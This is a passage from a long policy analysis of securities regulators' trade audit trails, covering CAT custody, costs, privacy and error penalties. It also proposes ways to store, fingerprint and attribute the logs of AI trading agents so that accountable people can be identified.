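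The SEC has used CAT data for policy as well as enforcement. In December 2022 it analyzed individual investors' orders from the first quarter of that year, most of which went to large trading firms called wholesalers instead of exchanges. It estimated that more competition for these orders could save investors about $1.5 billion a year, and proposed a rule that would have sent many of the orders to auctions. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

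The same month, the SEC charged a trader at a large asset manager and an accomplice with a $47 million front-running scheme. The trader allegedly tipped off the accomplice about the manager's big orders, and the accomplice traded the same stocks first. SEC staff said they had used the CAT to identify the accomplice's suspicious trading and work out how it made money. The evidence was that these trades came just before another firm's orders; viewed alone, they might have looked like a day trader's good luck.

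## Who holds the records: firms, self-regulators or the government

To catch a spoofer who uses two brokers, an investigator has to find out that both were serving the same customer. A regulator can ask the brokers who their customers are, or it can require every broker to send customer data to a central database in advance. Asking takes time and alerts the brokers to the investigation. With a database, the regulator can look up the customer immediately, but hackers also have a single place to break into.

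Custody of a record means holding it, controlling access to it and being able to delete it. US brokers have custody of most of their own files, and a company owned by the SROs has custody of the CAT. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the CAT.

### Files that stay at the firm

SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make, such as order tickets, account forms and a daily list of trades. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the broker must keep records: six years for the list of trades and three for order tickets and business messages.

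A firm can alter records it holds that might be used as evidence against it, so Rule 17a-4 also regulates storage. From 1997, a firm that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. If a broker recorded an order's time as 10:00 and later wanted to change it to 10:03, it could add a correction, but the original entry would remain. Many firms complied by copying everything into a separate archive that they never used in their daily business.

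In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative that lets a firm use an ordinary system in which staff can edit records, as long as the system keeps an audit trail from which an examiner can recreate the original. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it. If the broker changed 10:00 to 10:03, the examiner could recover the old time and see who changed it. This is more convenient for firms, but the protection depends on how well the edits are recorded by software that the firm itself runs.

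Firms previously needed an outside party that could download their electronic records and had promised to give them to regulators if the firm did not. The same amendments let firms appoint one of their own senior executives instead. Firms that do so no longer have to give an outsider access to all their records, but regulators have one fewer way to get records from an uncooperative firm.

Regulators collect trades from many firms at once through the electronic blue sheets, sending each firm a request for its trades in a particular stock over certain dates. The firm usually has about ten business days to reply. Its reply includes customers' names, addresses and tax numbers, which the CAT doesn't hold. But the firm learns from the request which stock and dates interest the regulator, and a dishonest firm can use the time before the deadline to prepare.

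Even perfect storage can't protect records that never reach it. In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million because its employees had for years discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had not kept the messages. Those employees included supervisors responsible for enforcing the firm's policy on such messages. The firm acknowledged that it had deprived SEC staff of evidence in other investigations. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined JPMorgan another $75 million. By late 2024 the SEC had brought similar cases against more than 100 firms, with penalties totaling more than $2 billion.

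None of these cases required anyone to tamper with an archive, because the archives could have been unaltered and still badly incomplete. Some in the industry objected that the SEC was punishing firms without showing that the missing messages hid any wrongdoing. That is a fair complaint about the size of the fines, but a regulator can hardly prove what was in a message the firm didn't keep. Its best chance is usually to find a copy kept by the person at the other end.

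### A repository that the self-regulators own

By contrast, regulatory staff at the SEC and the SROs can search the CAT without asking the broker, which never learns of the search. The broker has already reported, so it can't delay an investigation by answering slowly. It also can't change its reports after the correction deadline.

The self-regulatory organizations own the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) through a company called CAT LLC, and FINRA CAT runs it on Amazon's cloud servers. The 2016 plan required the system to support at least 3,000 regulatory users. Many of them work for exchanges that compete with one another and with large brokers for trades, so the plan allows them to use the data only for regulatory purposes. The CAT also records the exchanges' own conduct, so the exchanges jointly control a database that the SEC uses to oversee them.

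The loudest complaints have been about cost. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The SEC says the SROs' initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million, and it attributes part of the growth to much heavier trading than it had expected. The SROs approved roughly $156 million for 2026 (PolicyRisk, *SEC Probes Audit Trails*, 2026).

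The cost per event appears to be lower than forecast. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 154 trillion events of 2024 gives about $1.60 per million events, while the 2016 forecasts of $55.8 million and 14.6 trillion records give about $3.80 per million. The comparison is rough, partly because the first calculation mixes two years. Still, the CAT seems to have become much more expensive mainly because it took in ten times as much data as planned. These figures also leave out the brokers' own reporting costs. In 2016 the SEC estimated the total cost of the system, most of which fell on brokers, at about $1.7 billion a year.

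Brokers had another reason to object, because they paid most of the bill but had no vote on the budget, which the SROs set. Under a funding model that the SEC approved in 2023, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA each owed an equal fee on every trade. The SROs could then charge their third to brokers as well, so they could end up paying none of the budget they approved and had little reason to keep it down.

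Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, which represents regional brokers, took the SEC to court. On July 25, 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit ruled for them. It held that the SEC had not justified letting the SROs pass on all their costs and had relied on a 2016 economic analysis even though costs had since risen sharply. The court put its ruling on hold to give the SEC time to do a new analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025).

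PolicyRisk (2025) reported that in September 2025 the SROs proposed a revised model in which they promised not to create new fees to pass on their own share of CAT costs. Brokers still pay their share, and an SEC (2026) notice describes a new FINRA fee that charges them for CAT costs from May through December 2026.

### What the CAT holds about customers

The 2016 plan would have put the names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers of tens of millions of investors into the same system as their trades. The SEC removed these details in stages:

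| Order | What firms no longer had to report |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social Security and taxpayer numbers, dates of birth and account numbers of individuals |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of US individuals |
| January 2026 | Names and addresses of foreign individuals, companies and authorized traders, and employers' tax numbers |

The January 2026 order also made the earlier exemptions permanent and let the SROs delete the customer data they had already collected.

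An investigator can still connect a spoofer's two accounts. Each broker turns the customer's tax number into a code, and the CAT turns that code into a second one, which is the same for that customer at every broker. The database therefore shows that one person placed all the orders, but not who that person is. The regulator has to ask the broker for the name, often through the blue sheets. Brokers therefore still learn of the inquiry, but only after the regulator has the trades.

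Critics don't think this is enough. In April 2024 the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal advocacy group, sued the SEC and CAT LLC in a federal court in Texas on behalf of investors. It argued that Congress never authorized the CAT and that collecting everyone's trades without a warrant or any suspicion is an unconstitutional search. Removing names answers only part of this argument, since the government could still look up a person's trades by their code and then ask the broker for a name. The SEC can point to a 1976 Supreme Court ruling that bank customers have no constitutional privacy interest in records held by their bank. In 2018, however, the Court refused to apply that reasoning to long-term records of a phone's location, and it has not decided which of the two cases a complete history of someone's investments more closely resembles.

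The American Securities Association worries about both hackers and the government. Its president, Chris Iacovella, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Randall also reports that a lapse at the SEC involving sensitive data led to new calls to remove the remaining identifiers of individual investors.

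### The SEC's proposal to own the CAT

On April 16, 2026, the SEC asked the public what to do about the CAT. Its questions included whether to abolish the system, according to the law firm Katten's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*. By August its chairman, Paul Atkins, had instead told staff to draft a rule giving the SEC more responsibility for managing and funding the CAT. He wrote that investors and market participants wanted this change in a letter to the SROs' committee, which Markets Media published as *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (2026).

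The SEC's proposal, issued on November 20, would rescind Rule 613, which made the SROs build the CAT, and replace it with a new Rule 17a-26. According to *SEC moves to reshape Consolidated Audit Trail funding and oversight* (Umesh, 2026), exchanges, FINRA and brokers would have to keep substantially the same information as now and send it to the SEC "or its designee". The duty to report would come directly from the SEC rather than from a plan the SROs wrote. Atkins said the aim was a CAT "accountable in its governance and disciplined in its costs".

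For most brokers, daily reporting would change little. Atkins's August letter called for keeping the current infrastructure and reporting specifications. The proposal would write the existing clock tolerances into a federal rule and require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day. Firms would have to keep logs of these checks for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments are due by January 25, 2027, and Atkins thought the transition would probably not finish until late that year.

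Congress would fund the CAT through the SEC's budget, and the SEC would recover the money through user fees. It would probably use the Section 31 fee, which it collects from SROs on sales of securities and which brokers usually pass on to customers. The industry would probably still pay, but Congress would decide how much the SEC could spend.

Most of the organizations that pay for or run the CAT support this idea. Legis1 reports that FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe, the exchange MEMX and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers, all supported funding from appropriations. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA had blamed the present structure for "insular decision making" and cost overruns. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that SIFMA backs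 the proposal. SIFMA has also suggested that FINRA CAT could keep running the system for the SEC. Nasdaq and Cboe, which would become users of a database they now partly own, want a guarantee that all SROs get equal access to the data.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has long wanted the SEC to run the CAT but worries about the system's funding. It notes that the proposal acknowledges that uncertain appropriations could disrupt the system, and that the CAT might have to compete with the SEC's other programs for money, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). The government shutdown of October and November 2025 shows that the risk is real, because the SEC had to send most of its staff home for six weeks. The CAT did not depend on Congress for money at the time, but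 it would under the proposal.

The American Securities Association also welcomed the plan, though its president had warned of government surveillance. The proposal does not ease that worry, because it would give the government direct custody of trading records that a private company now holds. The SEC would then find it harder to argue that it only consults privately held records.

The SEC has not been an especially safe custodian either. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, its system for company filings, and stole earnings reports before publication. The SEC later alleged that traders made at least $4.1 million from them. The agency's inspector general found that its technology staff wiped the chairman's phone in 2023 and lost nearly a year of text messages, at a time when the SEC was fining brokers for failing to keep theirs.

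The Nasdaq case is a strong argument for the proposal. In 1996 the SEC had to demand data and tapes from a self-regulator that had not used them. If the SEC owned the database, it could check on an SRO without asking the SRO for anything. But the SEC would then be the weak point, because only Congress, the courts and its inspector general could notice if it stopped looking.

### Agent logs in each kind of custody

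At present a brokerage that uses AI agents keeps the logs itself. An order ticket that an agent fills in is still an order ticket under Rule 17a-3, but it is less clear whether Rule 17a-4 covers all the text a model produces on the way to an order. If a self-regulator wanted full logs, it would have the same choice of custodians as financial regulators:

| Custodian | Who can read the logs without asking the firm | Who can delay an investigation | Who can alter or delete entries | What one break-in exposes |
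|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Nobody outside it | The firm | The firm, unless its storage prevents it | One firm's logs |
| A self-regulator | Its staff and contractors | The firm until it reports, then the self-regulator | The self-regulator and its contractors | Every member's logs |
| A government agency | Its staff and contractors, and perhaps other agencies | The firm until it reports, then the agency | The agency and its contractors | Every reporting firm's logs |

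Who holds the records matters more for agent logs than for trade records because agent logs can reveal more. A CAT record of Chen's order would show 500 shares of XYZ and a customer code. The agent's log might also contain a private email in which the customer explains that she is selling her investments because of a divorce. It might also include the firm's standing instructions to the agent and notes on when its trading strategy buys, which a competitor would pay to see.

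The CAT kept personal data in labelled fields, so the SEC could address the privacy problem by dropping the fields for names and addresses and leaving the trades intact. This would not work for agent logs, because a name can turn up anywhere in a prompt, a web page or a summary the model wrote. Software can remove names, but it will miss some, and it may also delete the sentence that shows why the agent acted. The customer's email might identify her even without her name.

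The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would be a particularly awkward custodian, because the companies compete and their logs could reveal how each one's harness works, which tasks its agents fail at and what its customers are doing. The body could employ independent staff and forbid them to share anything, much as the 1996 settlement required the NASD to shield its staff from members' commercial interests. But each company would still have to trust a body that its rivals helped to fund. A government database would avoid that problem, but the civil-liberties objection would be stronger than it is for trading records, because people tell AI systems things they wouldn't tell a stockbroker.

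If the logs stay with the firms, the self-regulator needs the power to get them. FINRA's Rule 8210 lets its staff demand records and testimony, and FINRA can expel a firm or bar a person who refuses. An AI standards body without legal backing would have to write similar powers into its membership contracts, and a member could escape them by leaving. FINRA's members can't easily leave, because federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong.

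### What it would cost to collect the text

The CAT's $1.60 per million events is a poor guide to what a repository of full agent logs would cost. A trade record is a short row of mostly fixed-format fields, so a computer can check, for a tiny fraction of a cent, whether a time is valid or two order IDs match. One step in an agent's log may contain a 1,500-word document, which has to be read to judge whether the agent misused it.

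Suppose a language model does the reading at $1 per million tokens (the units in which models process text, each about three-quarters of a word). A step with 1,500 words of new text is about 2,000 tokens, so reading a million steps would cost $2,000, more than 1,200 times the CAT's figure. A person would then have to review whatever the model flagged.

Storage can also grow faster than the conversation itself, because a harness often resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, a log of only the new text contains 100,000 tokens. A log of everything the model received contains 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million, about 25 times as many. A standard would have to specify which version firms keep. The shorter log is enough only if the harness never drops or rewrites earlier text. Otherwise, nobody could tell from it exactly what the model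 received.

Central collection is still feasible. If a firm's agents take ten million steps a year, having a model read them all would cost $20,000 at that price, which is trivial for a large brokerage. Cost is a reason to leave the text out of the routine checks on every record, but confidentiality is a better reason to keep it out of the repository.

### Keeping the text and depositing fingerprints

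In a design between these extremes, the firm keeps its logs and deposits only their fingerprints outside the firm. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard formula calculates from a piece of text. Anyone with the same text gets the same string, and changing a single character gives a different one. The common SHA-256 formula produces 32 bytes however long the text is, so the fingerprints of ten million log entries take up 320 megabytes.

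The harness would calculate a fingerprint for each entry when writing it and send the fingerprint to the repository, which would record the time it arrived. Months later, an investigator who wanted to know what Chen had approved would ask the firm for the entry and calculate its fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints matched, the firm had not changed the entry since the deposit. The repository would never have held the customer's email. Because each entry has its own fingerprint, the firm could hand over the three entries that matter and keep the other five hundred private.

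Short entries need extra protection. If an entry can only be "yes" or "no", a member of the repository's staff could calculate the fingerprint of each and see which one matches. Social Security numbers have the same weakness, since there are fewer than a billion possible numbers and an ordinary computer can try them all. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to each entry before calculating its fingerprint. The firm has to keep that string with the entry, because nobody could check the entry without it.

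Fingerprints would make it risky for a firm to alter its records, but the firm could still delay producing them or claim to have lost them. A fingerprint proves that an entry existed but can't be used to recover its text. The self-regulator would therefore need a deadline for producing text and a rule that treats missing text as a violation in itself, as the SEC treated the unrecorded messages. The deposits would also reveal a little about a firm's activity even if nobody could read the entries, for example through a burst of fingerprints from a bank's merger team at midnight.

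The larger weakness is that nobody can search hashes for patterns. In the case of the delayed orders, the incriminating fact was that the firm had bought the same stock during 55 of 60 delays, which a store of hashes would never have revealed. So firms would also have to report some fields in readable form, such as the time, the agent, the tool it called, a code for the approver and the result. These are similar to the fields of a CAT record, and a repository could check them about as easily. The CAT now divides customer data in much the same way, with the repository holding codes that regulators can search and the brokers keeping the names.

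Who holds the fingerprints would also matter less than who holds the text. The custodian couldn't read the records from their fingerprints, so it could be the self-regulator, a government agency or a commercial company. A firm could send the same fingerprints to two custodians for very little extra money, and the evidence would then survive if one of them lost its copy through dishonesty or carelessness.

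## Errors in self-reported data and the penalties for them

A fingerprint can show that a firm has not changed an entry since writing it, but the entry may have been wrong from the start. Most of FINRA's recent reporting cases involve software and process mistakes, not lies. These mistakes still gave regulators false information, and some lasted for years.

### How a report goes wrong

A report can be missing or late, contain a wrong value, or carry a wrong identifier that links it to the wrong record or to none.

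Reports go missing even at firms that mean to file them. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Options Reporting Failures* describes a firm that left out or misreported more than 1.4 million options positions. When a customer entered into a second contract identical to the first, the firm's software overwrote the first record, so regulators saw the latest trade instead of the total. The software also set aside trades from accounts without a tax number, and nobody reviewed them. In a simpler case, according to the securities-law website RRBDLaw, the NASD alleged in 2003 that a firm had failed to submit required OATS data on 191 business days in a row, and later on another 35.

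Poor communication within a firm can lead it to report wrong values. The brokerage arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo changed how it booked bond trades, from trading for itself to acting for a client. Nobody told the bond desk, which kept reporting the trades the old way to TRACE, FINRA's system for bond trades. FINRA (2026) found this mistake in every corporate or Treasury bond trade report the firm submitted.

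Wrong links usually come from mismatched order IDs, like the two digits that Birch's software swapped.

### What each check can catch

The first check is *format validation*. The CAT's software looks for missing and invalid values, verifies the number of records in each file, and checks that they arrived on time, as FINRA (2020) explained in its proposal to retire OATS. It would reject an order with no time or for minus 500 shares, but would accept an order for 5,000 shares that should have been for 500.

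Matching a firm's records against another party's catches wrong IDs and some missing records, but only if the other party also files. Edward Jones failed to report about 2.7 million fractional-share trades between January 2018 and April 2021, according to GRIP's *FINRA disciplinary action update 2026/22* (2026). The firm had traded directly with its own customers, who don't file reports, so there was no second report to match against.

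Report cards give each firm a monthly summary of its errors. The CAT NMS Plan's *Industry Member Transaction Compliance Report Card Glossary* defines the error rate as the number of records with errors divided by the number processed. Each card shows the firm's rate beside the rates for the whole industry and for firms with similar volumes, and the number of days the firm's rate exceeded 5%.

The error rate leaves out missing records, so a firm that doesn't report a tenth of its orders can still have a rate of zero. The omission can even raise another firm's rate. If Alder doesn't report that it routed an order to Birch, Birch's record of receiving the order has nothing to link to and counts as an error for Birch. Alder's card lists the failure separately, as an error that names Alder, but it does not raise Alder's rate. Counting the failed link against Birch is fair when Birch mistyped the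 ID, but the same rule can make the headline rate favour the firm that reported less.

Someone who knows a firm's business can learn more from its report cards. The trading firm Flow Traders left a required marker off its TRACE reports for trades that carried no commission or mark-up. Its internal systems had recorded the marker, but a coding error kept it out of the reports. The firm made many such trades, yet its monthly report cards showed none with the marker. FINRA concluded that reviewing the cards should have alerted the firm, and fined it $75,000.

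*Examination of source files* means comparing reports with the firm's own order tickets and system records. It would have caught the mistakes at Intesa and Flow Traders, but it is slow, so examiners have to take samples. If 1% of a firm's reports are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong report. If one in 5,000 is wrong, the chance is 2%.

| Error | Format validation | Matching | Report card | Source files |
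|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blank or impossible value | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong routed order ID | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing report of an order sent to another firm | No | Yes | Only in a separate count | Yes |
| Missing report of an order that never left the firm | No | No | No | Yes |
| Plausible but wrong value that only one firm reports | No | No | Only if the totals look odd | Yes |
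| False time for a customer's phone call, entered at the start | No | No | No | No |

The error in the last row passes every check because the source file is also wrong. An examiner would need a recording of the call, or the customer's phone records, to expose it.

The checks also depend on people reviewing the right things. At J.P. Morgan Securities, a supervisor reviewed weekly reports on whether the firm's filings about new municipal bonds were on time, but the reports did not cover whether the filings were accurate. The firm made inaccurate or incomplete filings for 718 bond offerings, and FINRA (2026) fined it $140,000.

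### Measured error rates

When OATS started in 1999, it rejected 23% of the records that firms sent, and 2.79% arrived late. Error rates rose again after each of three later expansions to new kinds of orders and securities, but to much lower levels. By 2020, the error rate after corrections was usually about 1% or slightly less, according to FINRA.

FINRA would not retire OATS until the CAT had shown comparable accuracy. For stocks, it required average error rates over at least 180 days of no more than 5% as filed and 2% after correction, in each of several categories. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2021) gives the results for October 26, 2020 to April 26, 2021. Here they are beside the averages for the periods just after the three OATS expansions:

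| Error | OATS after expansions | CAT as filed | CAT after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected record | 2.42% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Failed link within a firm | – | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Failed link between brokers | 2.44% | 0.92% | 0.16% |
| Failed link from broker to exchange | 3.12% | 0.49% | 0.13% |
| Failed link from off-exchange trade to trade report | 0.86% | 0.66% | 0.47% |

The comparison is biased toward the CAT because the OATS figures cover the difficult period after each change, whereas FINRA began measuring the CAT four months after brokers started reporting to it. FINRA also put the CAT's overall error rate after correction at 1.01%, about the same as for OATS. That is higher than any rate in the last column, presumably because it combines errors from separate categories.

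Error rates were much higher in the CAT's first months. When FINRA CAT began linking records between brokers on August 10, 2020, as many as 40% failed to link, according to A-Team Insight's *The Next CAT Deadline is Here*. The rate fell to 20% by the end of August and 11% on October 2, when mismatched order IDs accounted for 56% of the failures. Firms had to correct all such errors from October 26, and over the next six months the rate averaged 0.92% even before corrections. The early figures come from a software vendor and may use a different denominator, but that is very unlikely to explain the whole drop.

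These rates cover only errors that automatic checks can find. Throughout the six months that FINRA measured, Goldman Sachs was reporting wrong values that it did not correct until 2023. The rates are also volume-weighted averages across all firms, so a small firm could get every record wrong without visibly changing them.

No comparable market-wide rate for TRACE appears to be public, but a single firm's data can be very bad. Intesa failed to report half of the corporate and Treasury bond trades that it should have, and every report it did file was wrong.

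Even a 1% error rate matters when records are linked, because one wrong record makes the whole chain inaccurate. If a chain has ten events and each record has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is about 90%. If each record has a 98% chance of being right, that falls to about 82%. For 99% of chains to be entirely right, each record would need about a 99.9% chance of being right.

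In practice errors cluster, because one coding mistake can affect thousands of records. With 1% of records wrong, the share of chains without an error lies between 90%, if no chain has more than one wrong record, and 99%, if the wrong records fill entire chains. A chain with an error may still be usable. A wrong ID cuts it in two, but a wrong marker on one record leaves the rest intact.

### What regulators have charged for bad data

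In October 2004 the NASD fined 18 firms a total of more than $1.2 million over OATS, as reported by Langton (2004), in *NASD sanctions 18 firms for OATS violations*. SG Cowen paid $800,000 of this, which leaves an average of about $24,000 for the others. Later fines for single firms were sometimes larger, but the number of records grew much faster:

| Firm | What it misreported | Period | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
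| SG Cowen (2004) | Millions of orders missing from OATS | Four years | $800,000 |
| Goldman Sachs Execution & Clearing | Many events missing from OATS, others inaccurate | About seven years for the missing events | $1.8 million |
| Citadel Securities (2024) | 42.2 billion CAT events with wrong data | June 2020 to August 2024 | $1 million |
| Goldman Sachs (2025) | 36.6 billion CAT events with wrong data | June 2020 to June 2023 | $1.45 million |
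| Alpaca Securities (2026) | 1.87 million late trade reports, among other errors | April 2021 to June 2025 | $300,000 |

Finextra's *Goldman Sachs fined $1.8m for reporting failures* reports that the missing events came from a private trading system that the firm ran. Citadel made 33 types of error, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities to Pay $1M Over CAT Reporting Failures* (2024). AltsWire's *Goldman Sachs Fined $1.45 Million for Billions of Misreported Trades* attributes Goldman's 2025 case to coding mistakes that mislabeled fields such as the customer's instructions on whether to display an order publicly. The fine also covered a separate technology failure in late 2021 that produced more than 90 million inaccurate order records.

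Citadel paid about $24 per million misreported events. Fining firms per event would make little sense, because one bad line of code can make a billion records wrong. At one cent per event, Citadel would have owed $422 million.

Regulators often also charge the firm with failing to supervise, because it had no reasonable system for finding its mistakes. FINRA brought that charge against Goldman in 2025 (FX News Group, *FINRA censures, fines Goldman Sachs for alleged rule violations*) and against Alpaca (FX News Group, *FINRA imposes $300k fine on Alpaca Securities for alleged trade reporting deficiencies*). The NASD also brought it in the case of the 191 days, and the 2004 settlements covered supervision as well as OATS. FX News Group's *Citadel Securities to pay $1M fine for alleged FINRA rule violations* mentions only the CAT reporting rules and FINRA's general conduct rule in the case of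 Citadel, which had built its own reporting system.

### When a fine is large enough

Suppose a firm cares only about money. Reporting properly costs it C, the chance that a regulator catches bad reporting is p, and the fine is F. The firm gains by reporting properly if p × F is greater than C. If proper reporting costs $500,000 and the chance of detection is 20%, the fine must exceed $2.5 million.

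None of the five fines in the table is that large. If the cost were $500,000, the larger Goldman fine would deter a firm only when the chance of detection was above 28%. That threshold is 34% for the 2025 Goldman fine, 50% for Citadel's and 63% for SG Cowen's. Alpaca's $300,000 fine would not be enough even if detection were certain.

The necessary fine depends heavily on the assumptions. A firm that gets caught usually has to fix its reporting as well as pay the fine, so it still pays the cost it tried to avoid. The condition then becomes p × (F + C) > C, and the necessary fine falls to $2 million. But if the $500,000 is an annual cost and the firm avoids it for four years, it saves $2 million, and the original condition requires a fine of more than $10 million. Nobody knows the true chance of detection either, because undetected errors aren't counted.

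The simple model also predicts much worse data than firms file, partly because firms have other reasons to report properly, such as avoiding legal bills and bad publicity. The chance of detection also varies greatly with the type of error. FINRA CAT finds nearly all broken links by noon the next day, so even a modest penalty can make fixing them worthwhile. It might never find a wrong value that is plausible and that no other firm reports. A $1 million fine may therefore be more than enough to deter the errors that computers catch but far too small to deter the others.

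The broker Liquidnet's record is some evidence that small fines don't work. Liquidnet paid $50,000 in 2022 over inaccurate public reports on how well it executed orders. In May 2026 it paid $250,000 over similar errors in 74 reports from 2018 to 2024 (Chmiel, 2026, *FINRA Censures TP ICAP's Liquidnet for Misclassifying 67 Million Orders*). So the errors continued after the first fine. But this is only one firm, and it may have struggled to fix its software rather than chosen not to fix it.

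The SEC has asked whether firms should pay a charge for late CAT reports, which cost money to reprocess. Because the system already detects late reports automatically, even a small charge could deter them. The charge would not address values that are plausible but incorrect.

### Do reporting cases crowd out more serious ones?

Reporting cases are attractive to an enforcer because the firm's own files usually prove the violation, the enforcer doesn't have to show intent, and most firms settle. A self-regulator could fill its annual statistics with these cases while leaving fraud and manipulation, which are harder to prove, unpunished.

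The numbers for 2025 don't suggest that this has happened on a large scale. FINRA brought 35 trade-reporting cases with about $5.9 million in fines, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). These made up about 8% of its 431 disciplinary actions, a total reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). But that total had fallen by 22% in a year, and case counts don't show how many hours staff spent on each kind of case. Some cases also combine the two. For example, FINRA announced a 2025 settlement with Robinhood that covered both CAT errors and failures to respond to signs of misconduct.

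The usual argument for bringing cases over inaccurate reporting is that surveillance fails on bad data, and a case against Credit Suisse supports it. Hundreds of millions of order and trade records never reached the software that the firm used to look for manipulation and insider trading. As a result, the firm missed possible spoofing and insider trading by its customers that FINRA found in its own analysis. Four of the firm's audits had found that its database was leaving out or garbling data. The firm agreed to pay $7.125 million to FINRA and other regulators, far more than any of the fines for inaccurate reports to the CAT.

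FINRA weakened the defence somewhat in 2020, when it wrote that the higher error rates after each expansion of OATS had been temporary and had not degraded its surveillance. Surveillance can evidently tolerate some errors, particularly scattered ones that firms soon correct. Missing orders, broken links and wrong customer codes do much more harm, especially when one firm repeats them for years. FINRA has good reason to pursue those cases hard, but much less reason to penalise errors in a field that no surveillance program uses.

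### Agent logs with nothing to match

Format validation would work about as well on agent logs as on trade reports. Matching would work less well, because most of what an agent does has no counterparty. The exchange's records could confirm the order in agent A7's log, and a data vendor might have a record of the price lookup. But only the firm's own software recorded Chen's instruction and approval, which a regulator would need to judge whether a person was in charge.

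Suppose a coding error makes the harness write "yes" whenever the approval window closes, even if Chen closed it without answering. Every entry has a valid value, a named user and a plausible time. A report card would show that Chen approved everything, but that may not look odd if people at other firms approve nearly everything too. The examiner can't compare the log with a source file, because the log is the source file. The error would pass all four checks and affect every approval at the firm. An examiner could find it by testing the harness, for example by closing the window without answering and checking what the harness wrote.

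Longer logs would also be more likely to contain an error. If each entry in a 50-step task has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, only about 61% of such tasks would have a fully correct log.

Penalties would also have to be larger. If the lack of matching records cut the chance of detection from 20% to 2%, a fine would have to exceed $25 million to deter a firm that could save $500,000 by keeping poor logs. A new standards body could hardly impose fines of that size on members who are free to leave. It would do better to raise the chance of detection, which for most entries means getting a record of the same event from someone other than the firm.

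## Tying a logged action to an accountable person

An exchange's record can confirm that agent A7 placed an order, but it doesn't identify Chen, the person accountable for the agent. The exchange receives only a broker's name, a connection and some codes. To discipline someone or ask what happened, a regulator has to be able to trace one of those codes to a person.

US stock regulators can use several:

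| Identifier | What it stands for | Who can match it to a name |
|---|---|---|
| Registration number | A brokerage firm or a registered representative | Anyone, on FINRA's public website |
| Firm Designated ID | An account at one broker | That broker |
| CAT Customer ID | One customer at every broker | The customer's brokers |
| Large-trader number | A person or company that controls very large trades | The SEC |

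The CAT Customer ID is the code that remained in the CAT after the SEC removed names and tax numbers. SEC Rule 13h-1 requires anyone whose trades in listed stocks and options reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, to register with the SEC and give their large-trader number to their brokers.

These codes mostly show whose money was traded. A regulator could use the CAT to trace the order that the broker held for four minutes to the firm and the customer, but not to the employee, because CAT order records contain the firm's registration number and not the representative's. To identify the employee, the regulator would need the firm's own order ticket. Rule 17a-3 requires the ticket to identify the employee responsible for the account and anyone else who entered or accepted the order.

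### The person watching the machine

Futures exchanges identify the individual in the order itself. CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, requires an operator ID on every order that reaches Globex, its electronic trading platform. Under *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020), only the person assigned an individual ID may use it. The clearing member, a firm that guarantees the trades, must record who had which ID and keep that history for at least five years, so an investigator can still trace an ID to its user after that person has left.

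For an automated trading system, the ID must identify whoever is operating and monitoring the system at that moment. If one trader starts an algorithm in Chicago and another monitors it overnight from London, the overnight orders must carry the London trader's ID. People who monitor a system together may share a team ID, with each person's role on file, but the firm needs a new ID when the shift changes. It can't list an executive who is financially responsible for the system as head trader on every shift. One person may run as many systems as they can monitor effectively.

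Each order also carries a flag marking it as manual or automated. CME Group introduced the flag in June 2011, and its *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012) announced that the flag would enter the rulebook that October. According to CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020), a manual order is one that an individual enters directly and that goes to the market whole. An order that a person types in counts as automated if an algorithm then manages how it reaches the market. Firms must log the flag with every message to and from Globex, along with a timestamp that the person entering the order cannot change.

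CME Group's *Point of Order Origination*, a technical page for firms that connect to Globex, still includes the requirement. The platform rejects any order whose flag has a value other than the two it allows. This check validates only the format, so CME Group also audits whether the values are true. Orders must also include the location of the person behind the operator ID, and each trading system must send its name and version number when it logs on.

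Under these definitions, an order that Chen placed through agent A7 would count as automated because software generated it, even though Chen requested and approved it. The flag shows how an order was entered but not who decided to trade.

### Separate fields for the decision and the execution

When an investment firm in the European Union reports a trade to its regulator, one field identifies who within the firm made the investment decision, and a separate field identifies who was responsible for the execution. Each field holds either a person's national identification code or a code for an algorithm. These rules, set out in Delegated Regulation 2017/590, have applied since January 2018. They also require the firm to give each algorithm its own code, use it consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm.

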